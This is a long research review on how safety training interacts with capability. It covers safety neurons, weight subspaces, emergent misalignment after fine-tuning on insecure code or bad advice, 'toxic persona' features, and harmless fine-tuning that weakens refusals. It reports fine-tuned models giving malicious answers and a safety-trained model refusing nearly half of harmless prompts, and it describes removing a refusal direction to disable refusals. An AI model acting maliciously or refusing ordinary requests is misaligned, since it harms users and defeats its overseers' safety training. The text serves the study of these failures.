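Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for recognising harmful requests in its reasoning, keeping both its reasoning and its answer harmless, and offering safe advice. It trains the model on reasoning problems at the same time and adjusts safety updates that conflict with this reasoning training, a technique covered in a later section. The researchers applied SAVeR² to three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1, and tested them on mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

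| Model size (parameters) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | Safety tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 0.7 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 percent, so weak safety training alone does not explain the small loss in capability. The averages obscure some losses on individual tests, however. The same model lost 6.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and the largest of the three models lost 3.1 points on general knowledge.

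Other methods in the same comparison also reduced capability less than Huang and colleagues' results would suggest. Five of them lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by between 2.0 and 5.6 points. Training on STAR-1 lowered it by 4.0 points, compared with 17.1 points in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different starting models and tests, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that the loss from training on a given safety dataset is not fixed.

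A definition based on reasoning scores also leaves out an important side effect, the refusal of harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model that kept nearly all its reasoning ability refused 47.7 percent of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 4.7 percent before SAVeR². Many of these prompts resemble harmful ones on the surface, so the rate in everyday use would probably be lower. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training, the refusal rate dropped to 22.3 percent, still well above the original 4.7 percent, and the model's average on two safety tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1 percent.

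Safety training can therefore preserve most of a model's reasoning ability, at least in these models and tests. It may still make the model less willing to help, and the best evidence on shared neurons concerns this conflict between safety and helpfulness.

### Finding neurons that matter for safety

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that safety training affects most. They studied Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which are now several generations old. They trained each model first on ordinary conversations and then to prefer harmless answers. They kept the original weights fixed and learned only a multiplier for the activations in the MLP blocks. Each neuron therefore had the same connections before and after safety training, so its activations could be compared.

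The researchers ran both versions on the same text, made up of 200 prompts and the answers that the model had given before safety training. Let a and a′ be a neuron's activations before and after safety training on a given token. Its change score is

√(average of (a − a′)² over all the tokens in the answers)

A high score means that a neuron behaves differently after safety training, but not that the difference matters. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues copied the activations of the highest-scoring neurons from the safety-trained model into the earlier one at every token of the earlier model's answer.

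Copying 20,000 neurons, or 5.7 percent of the MLP neurons in Llama 2 7B, restored most of the effect of safety training. On harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset, the model's average harmfulness score (lower is safer) fell from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for the fully safety-trained model. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no effect. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, copying the selected neurons lowered the score from 5.0 to −8.0, compared with −11.0 for full safety training.

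These neurons do not seem to be dedicated to safety. Chen and colleagues examined which words some of the top neurons in Llama 2 made more likely, and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing obviously related to harm. They conclude that the neurons already exist in the original model and that safety training uses them.

### Exchanging activations between a safe model and a helpful one

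Chen and colleagues then repeated the search with seven preference datasets, two each for safety, helpfulness and reasoning, and one for extracting information from text. For each dataset, they ranked the neurons by change score. In Llama 2, the safety and helpfulness rankings correlated strongly with each other, but much more weakly with the rankings for reasoning and information extraction. Mistral gave similar results. In Gemma, one of the safety datasets did not fit the pattern, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's small size.

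Two tasks can change the same neurons without competing for them, so the team tested whether the shared neurons affected both harmlessness and helpfulness. They identified about 15,000 neurons that were important in both a model trained to be harmless and a model trained to be helpful, then copied these neurons' activations from one model into the other. The table shows how the receiving model's scores on BeaverTails questions changed.

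| Model | Activations copied from | Copied into | Change in cost (higher is less safe) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Helpful model | Safe model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Safe model | Helpful model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Helpful model | Safe model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Safe model | Helpful model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Helpful model | Safe model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
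| Gemma 7B | Safe model | Helpful model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In all three models, the helpful model's activations made the safe model more helpful but less safe, and the safe model's activations made the helpful model safer but less helpful. The same neurons influenced both behaviours, and their effect depended on how active they were. If the behaviours had depended on separate neurons, changing one set should have affected at most one behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons.

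The experiment strongly supports the first part of this claim, that safety and helpfulness share neurons. It doesn't show that they need incompatible activations, because it replaced one complete pattern of activations with another. Suppose safety depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and helpfulness depends on the first minus the second. Safety training might produce the activations (1, 1), which score 2 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Helpfulness training might produce (1, −1), which score 0 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Swapping these patterns would give the same kind of result as in the table, but the activations (2, 0) would score 2 on both.

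The choice of questions also creates some of the conflict between safety and helpfulness. The researchers measured both on BeaverTails, a dataset for testing harmful behaviour. When someone asks how to hurt a person, a more helpful answer is usually less safe, whichever neurons produce it. A similar exchange on harmless questions would better test whether safe activations make a model less useful in general.

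The shared neurons also do not explain the losses that Huang and colleagues measured, which were in mathematics and science, because the neurons that mattered for safety were largely different from those that mattered for reasoning. However, Chen and colleagues changed only the multipliers for neurons, whereas Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights, so their safety training had many more ways to disturb other abilities.

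### Looking for a safety subspace in the weights

Even if safety training affects the same neurons as other training, it could change their weights in a distinctive combination. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations in five open Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They began by subtracting the weights of each original model from those of its aligned version, the one that its developer had trained to follow instructions and behave safely. For every weight matrix, the result is a matrix of changes, Δ. A method called singular value decomposition breaks Δ into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the total change they account for. The top k directions define a subspace, meaning the set of all combinations of those directions. If U is the matrix with these directions as its columns,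 then

UUᵀΔ′

is the part of any other update Δ′ that lies in the subspace. Some proposed defences rely on the idea that such a subspace contains a model's safety behaviour, so that protecting it would protect safety.

To test this idea, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update that lay in the alignment subspace. The subspace contained about the same proportion of each update, and no more than a random subspace of equal size did. A subspace specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update.

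The alignment directions had a larger effect on behaviour than random ones. The table shows results for two of the models when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The mathematics scores come from the copies trained on mathematics, and the harmfulness scores from the copies trained on harmful answers.

| Part of the update kept | Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics (%) | Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness | Llama 2 7B, mathematics (%) | Llama 2 7B, harmfulness |
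|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2.80 | 20 | 1.74 |
| Random directions | 17 | 3.05 | 23 | 1.91 |
| Top alignment directions | 21 | 3.29 | 24 | 2.34 |
| All | 36 | 4.07 | 30 | 3.41 |

In Llama 3.2 1B, the top alignment directions produced 35 percent of the improvement in mathematics and 39 percent of the increase in harmfulness, about twice as much as random directions in both cases. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any kind of training has a strong effect along these directions.

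Llama 2 7B fits this conclusion less well. The alignment directions produced 36 percent of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10 percent for random directions, but they barely differed from random ones for mathematics. They may have mattered somewhat more for safety than for mathematics in this model. However, mathematics performance improved by only ten percentage points, so rounding alone could change the comparison.

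In a second experiment, the researchers tried to filter harm out of a fine-tuning update. They fine-tuned the models on a dataset that was 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment subspace. This lowered both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate but lowered mathematics accuracy less sharply, so it filtered out harm better than removing the alignment subspace did.

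### How much different updates overlap

Safety might still occupy some other subspace, outside the top directions of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues reasoned that, if so, training a model to be safe and training it to be harmful should both change that subspace, in opposite ways. The dominant directions of those two updates should then be more similar to each other than to those of an unrelated update.

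To compare two updates, they took as many of each one's top directions as it needed to account for a chosen share of the total change. Suppose one update has p such directions, **u**₁ to **u**ₚ, and the other has q, **v**₁ to **v**_q. The overlap between the two subspaces is

Σ (**u**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)² / min(p, q)

with the sum running over every pair. This is the squared overlap used earlier for features, scaled so that it is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Two random subspaces in a space of d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(p, q)/d. For 400 directions each in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.1.

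Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the most similar pair. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, perhaps partly because both started from the same aligned model and used similar training settings, whereas the alignment update started from the original model.

That explanation does not work for another version of the experiment, in which Ponkshe and colleagues made their own safety-trained models by training the original ones only on safe answers. There, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update, even though the two had different starting points. But this safety training lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scored 1.74, so the update may be weak evidence about where safety is located in the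 weights.

The team also tested whether the result depended on the training method or layer. It found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B after training the model on preferences between safer and less safe answers. It also repeated the projection experiments on ten layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one at a time, and could not separate safety from mathematics in any of them.

### Harmful and harmless prompts in activation space

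Even if safety and mathematics training change similar parts of the weights, harmful and harmless prompts could produce distinct activations. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this with 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics and two of harmful text. They recorded the activation vector of the last token the model generated, extracted the dominant directions for each dataset and measured how much these directions overlapped in the same way.

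The mathematics prompts and the harmful prompts shared more directions than chance would predict, and in some cases more than the two harmful datasets shared with each other. The researchers take this as evidence that models process harmful and harmless requests through the same general-purpose directions, with no separate region for harm.

This result is weaker than it might appear, because two groups of activations can share their dominant directions and still be easy to tell apart. For example, harmful prompts might produce points (x, 0.1) in a plane and harmless prompts points (x, −0.1), with x ranging from −10 to 10 in both groups. Nearly all the variation is along the first axis, so both groups have the same dominant direction and the overlap is almost 1. Yet the sign of the second coordinate identifies every harmful prompt.

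Something like this may happen in real models. Chen and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of a prompt. It predicted whether the model's answer would be harmful, with an average accuracy of 79.4 percent on four datasets not used in training. Ponkshe and colleagues' results therefore count against the idea that harmful requests have their own dominant directions, but a model may still represent harmfulness in a way that a linear method can detect.

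### Neurons, subspaces and single directions

Other research has found that some refusal behaviour is localised. Ponkshe and colleagues describe earlier work that found a single direction in activation space with a strong effect on refusal. Removing it stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This work describes the network at a different level from the studies that found safety and capability entangled, so it does not necessarily conflict with them.

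A single direction barely affects the overlap between large subspaces. If two updates each have 400 dominant directions and share all but one, their overlap is 399/400, or 0.9975, even though the unshared direction could control refusal.

A single direction is also compatible with thousands of safety neurons. Each MLP neuron adds a small amount to the activation vector that later layers take as input, so many neurons can together move that vector along one direction. The same neurons can move it along a perpendicular direction when the model gives a helpful answer. Safety and helpfulness would then share neurons but not directions, and they would not necessarily interfere with each other.

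Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist, but dispute the stronger claim that a model has a stable subspace that contains only its safety behaviour and that engineers could protect without affecting what the model learns. A direction that controls refusal in one version of a model may lose its effect after further training. They also cite research that found several directions involved in safety, and research in which removing a small set of weights made a model less safe but freezing those weights during fine-tuning did not keep it safe.

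Refusal is also only one part of safety. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that evidence of localised refusal applies to particular model families and does not show that a model is safe overall. For example, Sun and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 gave a safe final answer to 94.6 percent of the prompts in one benchmark, but its reasoning met the benchmark's safety standard only 38.0 percent of the time. A mechanism that controls whether the final answer is a refusal may have little effect on the reasoning before it.

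None of these experiments shows whether safety and capability overlap because of reuse or superposition. Reuse is plausible because a model needs much the same representation of a request's meaning to determine whether to refuse it as to answer it. If superposition were the main cause, larger models might separate safety and capability more clearly. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such separation in Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but this is a narrow range, and larger models may also have more features to fit in. Reuse is also compatible with a localised refusal mechanism, because a model could use the same circuits to process the meaning of every request and a much smaller part of the network to determine whether to answer.

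## How training on a narrow task changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing code or giving medical advice, can change how it answers questions on unrelated subjects. One possible reason is superposition. Another is that the model reuses one general concept for many kinds of behaviour.

### From insecure code to harmful answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code that contained a security vulnerability. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?" Some of its answers were openly malicious, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of experts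 surveyed about the experiment failed to predict the result.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with other training data. The team trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Incorrect advice in each field made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is not simply a loss of safety training.

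The proportion of harmful answers varies widely. Wang and colleagues describe another team's experiment in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, while 99 percent of their answers remained coherent.

### How strengthening one feature can strengthen another

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, explain the effect by overlap between features. Suppose that fine-tuning strengthens a target feature t, such as "insecure code", by adding α times its direction to the activation vector **h**:

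Δ**h** = α**w**ₜ

The reading of another feature j then changes by

**w**ⱼ · Δ**h** = α(**w**ⱼ · **w**ₜ)

When fine-tuning strengthens one feature, a second feature grows in proportion to its overlap with the first. For example, if the target feature has direction (1, 0) and a harmful feature has direction (0.2, 0.98), their overlap is 0.2. Fine-tuning that moves the activation vector from (0, 0) to (3, 0) then raises the target feature's value by 3 and the harmful feature's value by 0.6.

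This is ordinary interference, caused by training rather than the input. Later training steps would correct the side effect only if it increased the error on the training examples, and a stronger "toxic" feature may have little effect on the code a model writes.

The derivation leaves out two steps. A small rise in a feature's reading may have no effect if later layers filter out weak readings, as the offsets in the toy model allow. Fine-tuning also changes weights rather than activations themselves, so the account works only if the new weights strengthen the insecure-code feature even when the prompt contains no code. There is some evidence that they do. Minegishi and colleagues found that as Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned, its activations on ordinary test questions moved closer to both insecure-code and toxic features, and it gave more misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026)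 found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test questions. The shifts were more alike when the two sets of prompts shared more directions before fine-tuning.

### How close task features are to harmful ones

Minegishi and colleagues tested their explanation on five open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked the copies eight test questions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored at least 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment.

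They found the relevant features using sparse autoencoders trained by other researchers. They selected the 100 features whose activity best distinguished insecure from secure code, and the 100 that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. They then averaged the highest overlaps between the two groups, and did the same for secure code. The original models gave no misaligned answers.

| Model | Overlap of secure-code and toxic features | Overlap of insecure-code and toxic features | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
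|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, insecure-code features were closer to toxic features than secure-code features were. In Gemma 2 2B, incorrect health, career and legal advice also overlapped more with toxic features (0.25 to 0.28) than correct advice did (about 0.05). An overlap of 0.05 is roughly what chance would produce, because the highest of 100 overlaps with random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space is typically about 0.05.

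However, the amount of overlap does not reliably predict how misaligned a model becomes. Across all five models the correlation is close to zero, although among the three Gemma models, those with more overlap gave more misaligned answers. Llama 3.1 8B had the most overlap but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss 20B. Overlap also doesn't explain why training on secure code led to 56 misaligned answers in the smallest Gemma model and none in the largest, since the overlap with toxic features was about the same in both.

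Another weakness of the measure is that a feature appearing in both groups has an overlap of 1 with itself. An average of 0.209 could therefore mean that about a sixth of the features were in both groups while the rest were no closer than chance. The model would then be using the same features for insecure code and toxic text, which is reuse rather than superposition.

### Removing the examples nearest to harmful features

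If overlap causes emergent misalignment, removing the training examples closest to toxic features should reduce it. Minegishi and colleagues started with a mixture of secure and insecure code and removed the half whose activations were most similar to the toxic features. For comparison, they removed half at random, or removed the examples that a language model judged dangerous. They also measured perplexity on insecure code, which is lower when the model predicts the code better.

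| Training data | Gemma 2 2B, misaligned answers | Gemma 2 2B, perplexity on insecure code | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 | 62 |
| Half removed at random | 84 | 1.766 | 53 |
| Examples removed by a model judge | 59 | 1.820 | not reported |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 | 27 |

Removing the nearest examples reduced misaligned answers by 34.5 percent in the smaller model and by 56 percent in the larger one. This method clearly worked better than removing examples at random, but its result differed from the model judge's by only two answers, which is too few to mean much.

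The filter may have picked out particular examples that do more to cause misalignment, rather than simply removing insecure code. Simple removal would fit one result: training Gemma 2 2B on secure code alone produced 56 misaligned answers, almost the same as the 57 after filtering the training data. But if the filter had removed nearly all the insecure examples, the model should have predicted insecure code worse than it did after random removal, and it predicted it slightly better.

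In either case, the result doesn't show that superposition is responsible. An example could be close to a toxic feature because it activates an unrelated feature whose direction happens to overlap, or because it contains something harmful that activates a general feature for harm. Removing the example would help under both explanations.

### A general character learned before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation based on personas, the characters a model learns to imitate from its original training text. A model that has learned to write a malicious character's words can already produce bad advice. When the model is then trained on bad advice, strengthening that character makes the advice more likely, which reduces the training error. But the same character also recommends crimes and wants to control people, so the model becomes harmful on other subjects too.

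To find such characters, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared the features' average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, and selected 1,000 candidates. They then tested each candidate by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. Ten features had the strongest effects. Adding their directions to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

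The most effective feature was one the researchers named "toxic persona", and several of the others were related to sarcasm. In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character. The feature became more active in every misaligned model, and this increase perfectly separated them from the aligned ones. The increase was already present when only 5 percent of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, even though models trained on that mix gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

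Reinforcement learning gave similar results. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers, it became misaligned on other subjects. A reward is a number and carries much less information than thousands of written examples, which suggests that the model already had a representation of misaligned behaviour. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

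In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

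Recovery is also easier to explain if the model has learned a general character. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. A similar number of examples of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the habit of writing insecure code is at least partly separable from the general misalignment. Some other misaligned behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

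### Why training finds the general solution

If a general character causes the misalignment, a model might still learn the bad advice without adopting that character. Soligo and colleagues trained models to do this by adding a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from a reference. The models learned to give harmful answers on the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned.

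Without the penalty, training led to the general solution, which had lower loss and changed less when the researchers perturbed it. It also influenced the model's predictions more on the kind of text used in pretraining. The researchers conclude that general misalignment is the more efficient and stable way for a model to learn the task. In a less direct test, Zhang and colleagues tried different schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. None led to a clearly better aligned model with similar or lower training loss, though such solutions may still exist.

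Lower loss is what one would expect if the general character helps with the task. Under the simplest superposition account, strengthening a harmful feature is a side effect and doesn't improve the fit to the training data. Overlap could still make the narrow solution less efficient, because avoiding the side effect takes a larger update. To raise the target feature's reading by one unit while leaving a second feature with overlap c unchanged, the shortest possible change to the activation vector has length

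1/√(1 − c²)

The restricted change is only 2 percent longer than the unrestricted one when the overlap is 0.2, but more than twice as long when the overlap is 0.9. Avoiding many harmful features at once would require a longer change, but if the narrow solution turns out to be much less efficient, small chance overlaps are unlikely to be the reason.

Soligo and colleagues also found that different fine-tuning datasets led to the same direction for general misalignment. In an early draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter disputes that there is one shared direction. Among six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for bad medical advice were about 100 degrees from those for profanity and malice, close to a right angle. But Hunter trained the profane and malicious models and other teams trained the other four, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. Even if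 several directions exist, each could be a general concept that the model reuses. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activated different combinations of their ten features.

### Telling packing from reuse

An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by changing the angle between the insecure-code and toxic features while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If superposition causes the misalignment, moving the features apart should prevent it. If the model reuses a general character, fine-tuning should still strengthen that character because it helps to predict the training examples. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done such an experiment and their evidence is mainly correlational.

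Another test would suppress the general character during fine-tuning and measure how quickly the model learns the narrow task. Slower learning would suggest that the character had been helping the model learn the task; otherwise, it would more likely be a side effect. Soligo and colleagues used a penalty that resembles this test, but it restricts the model's outputs in general, which alone could raise the training loss.

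Comparing models of different sizes might also help. With insecure code, the number of misaligned answers fell from 97 to 63 to 6 as Gemma model size increased. With incorrect health advice, the number rose from 297 to 546 and then fell to 22, and career and legal advice also produced a rise followed by a fall. Width alone does not determine the result, and these models also differ in other ways.

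The content of the side effects is better evidence for reuse. Training on insecure code or on bad advice in many fields leads to malicious behaviour. If features overlapped only because space was limited, training on insecure code might as easily strengthen a feature for cooking or French grammar. Minegishi and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that features end up close together when they often occur in the same text. For instance, forum posts about insecure code may also contain abusive language. But these features would be close because they are related, not because the network lacked room, so a wider network would not necessarily separate them.

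The evidence therefore favours reuse of a general concept as the main cause, though overlap between features may contribute. It is not conclusive, because steering along the toxic persona direction may also affect every feature that overlaps with it.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contain nothing incorrect or harmful. The model usually becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests but, unlike in emergent misalignment, it doesn't necessarily give malicious answers to ordinary questions.

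*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two small models on 520 harmful requests. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The researchers used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full |
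|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Training Qwen3 on a hundred mathematics problems damaged its safety almost as much as training it on bad medical advice. Springer and colleagues conclude that some loss of safety is unavoidable, but in their own experiments, training Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on summaries or mathematics problems did not make it more harmful.

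### Why starting at right angles may not be enough

The damage from harmless data is surprising if safety depends on only a few directions in the space of weights. Springer and colleagues approximate the loss of safety after a small change Δ**θ** in the weights as

½ Δ**θ**ᵀF Δ**θ**

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities for safe answers respond to a weight change in each direction. Where the response is large, the curvature is high and a small step does a lot of damage. If d of a model's n weight directions are sensitive in this way, an average of only d/n of a random update's squared length lies along them. With 1,000 sensitive directions out of a billion, that fraction is one millionth.

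Training updates are not random, however, and their direction changes as training continues. An example with two weights, x and s, shows how this can cause damage. Both start at zero, and the model's output on a new task is x(1 + cs), where c is a constant. The correct output is 1, so training minimises

½(1 − x(1 + cs))²

Safety depends only on s, and changing s causes damage of ½λs², where λ is the curvature. At the start, x is zero and changing s has no effect on the output, so the first update changes only x, at right angles to the safety direction. Once x has grown, increasing s also raises the output, so training begins to change it. After a short training time t, x is about t and s is about ct²/2. The damage is then about

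λc²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so safety can seem stable at first and then fail quickly. The drift occurs only if c is not zero, meaning the weight that matters for safety is also useful for the new task.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Early in training, damage to safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time if three conditions hold. Safety must depend on a few directions with high curvature, the first update must barely move the weights along those directions, and the curvature of the new task's loss must bend later updates towards them. Removing the safety-relevant part of every update would prevent the damage in the two-weight example. In a real model, the researchers argue, engineers would also have to keep recalculating the sensitive directions, because these rotate as the weights change.

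Their experiments support only part of this theory. They found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, but they measured it on only 100 safe answers, so those directions may not matter as much for ordinary text. Measuring how strongly curvature bends the updates would have required too much computation, so they measured how much the final weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions instead. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was mostly higher for datasets that did more damage, but with LoRA it did not reliably indicate the damage. Even a perfect match would not show whether the weights moved into those directions immediately or drifted into them later.

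*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a few unusual training examples that push the weights directly against the safety training can cause the loss of safety, as is commonly thought, but that the loss can also happen without them. In those experiments, harmless fine-tuning left the model's internal representation of safety intact but weakened its connection to refusal, mainly in later MLP blocks. A fine-tuned model may therefore still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

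## A geometric model of the trade-off between safety and capability

Comparing benchmark scores reveals the alignment tax only after safety training. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, proposes estimating it beforehand from the angle between the direction that makes a model safer and the directions that improve its capabilities. The paper reports no experiments. Young shows that several existing findings fit the theory but doesn't count them as evidence, because they would fit any theory in which safety and capability range smoothly from full conflict to independence.

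### Directions and a budget

The theory describes the activation vector **h** at one layer, and d now stands for the layer's width. The safety direction **v** has length one, and **v** · **h** measures the safety-relevant content of the activations. For each capability i, let fᵢ(**h**) be a smooth measure of performance, such as the probability of a correct answer. The capability direction **c**ᵢ is the gradient of fᵢ, rescaled to length one, so a small change to **h** in this direction improves that capability fastest.

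Safety training shifts the activation vector by **δ**, whose length cannot exceed a budget B. The budget stands for the KL penalty that many training methods use to keep a model's outputs close to those of the original. The resulting changes in safety and in capability i are

ΔS = **v** · **δ** and ΔCᵢ = **c**ᵢ · **δ**

The capability subspace consists of all linear combinations of the capability directions. The safety direction has one part inside this subspace and one part perpendicular to it, and the tax rate τ is the squared length of the part inside. With a single capability direction at an angle α to the safety direction, τ = cos²α.

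### Deriving the frontier

With one capability, how much safety can a given budget buy? Let **u** be the direction perpendicular to **c** for which

**v** = cos α **c** + sin α **u**

Any part of the shift that is perpendicular to both **c** and **u** uses up budget without affecting safety or capability. The best shift is therefore ΔC **c** + r **u**, and since its length is at most B, r is at most √(B² − ΔC²). Taking the inner product with **v** gives the largest safety gain for a chosen change in capability:

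ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If capability must stay exactly the same, ΔC is zero and the gain is B sin α, or

B√(1 − τ)

Young calls this the tax-free gain. The formula also holds for several capabilities. A shift that leaves all of them unchanged must be perpendicular to the whole capability subspace, so the gain comes only from the component of **v** perpendicular to that subspace, which has length √(1 − τ).

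### One tax rate, two opposite effects

If B is 1 and the angle is 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so the tax rate is 0.25 and the free gain is 0.866. At 120 degrees the cosine is −0.5. The tax rate and free gain are the same, but the frontiers are mirror images of each other.

| Change in capability | Largest safety gain at 60° | Largest safety gain at 120° |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
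| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

An engineer who wants as much safety as possible moves the activations straight along **v**, which raises safety by 1. At 60 degrees this also raises capability by 0.5, but at 120 degrees it lowers capability by 0.5. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so a high tax rate can mean either that safety and capability conflict or that they help each other.

At 60 degrees, letting capability rise by 0.5 increases the safety gain from 0.866 to 1, so holding capability fixed is a mistake. Strictly speaking, a Pareto frontier contains only the points where improving one thing means giving up some of the other. At 60 degrees, those are the points where capability rises by between 0.5 and 1. Young applies the term to the whole curve, including the part where both can improve.

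The paper's wording is inconsistent about the sign. After defining the tax rate, Young writes that at τ = 1 "any safety gain requires capability loss", and in the introduction describes the trade-off at an angle of zero as "linear and unavoidable". But at zero degrees the frontier formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. A later list of regimes makes the same mistake, describing angles near zero as the hard case in which a safety gain requires an almost equal loss of capability, which is true only near 180 degrees. A corollary on "negative tax" gets the sign right, showing that improving a capability can increase the safety gain.

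With several capabilities, safety can improve without any capability loss even when the tax rate is 1. For example, let the safety direction be (0, 1) and the capability directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The two capabilities have individual tax rates of 0 and 0.36, but together they span the whole plane, so the joint rate is 1 and the free gain is zero. Yet moving one unit along the safety direction leaves the first capability unchanged and raises the second by 0.6. To first order, some shift improves safety without reducing any capability unless the safety direction **v** points exactly opposite to a weighted sum of the capability directions with no negative weights.

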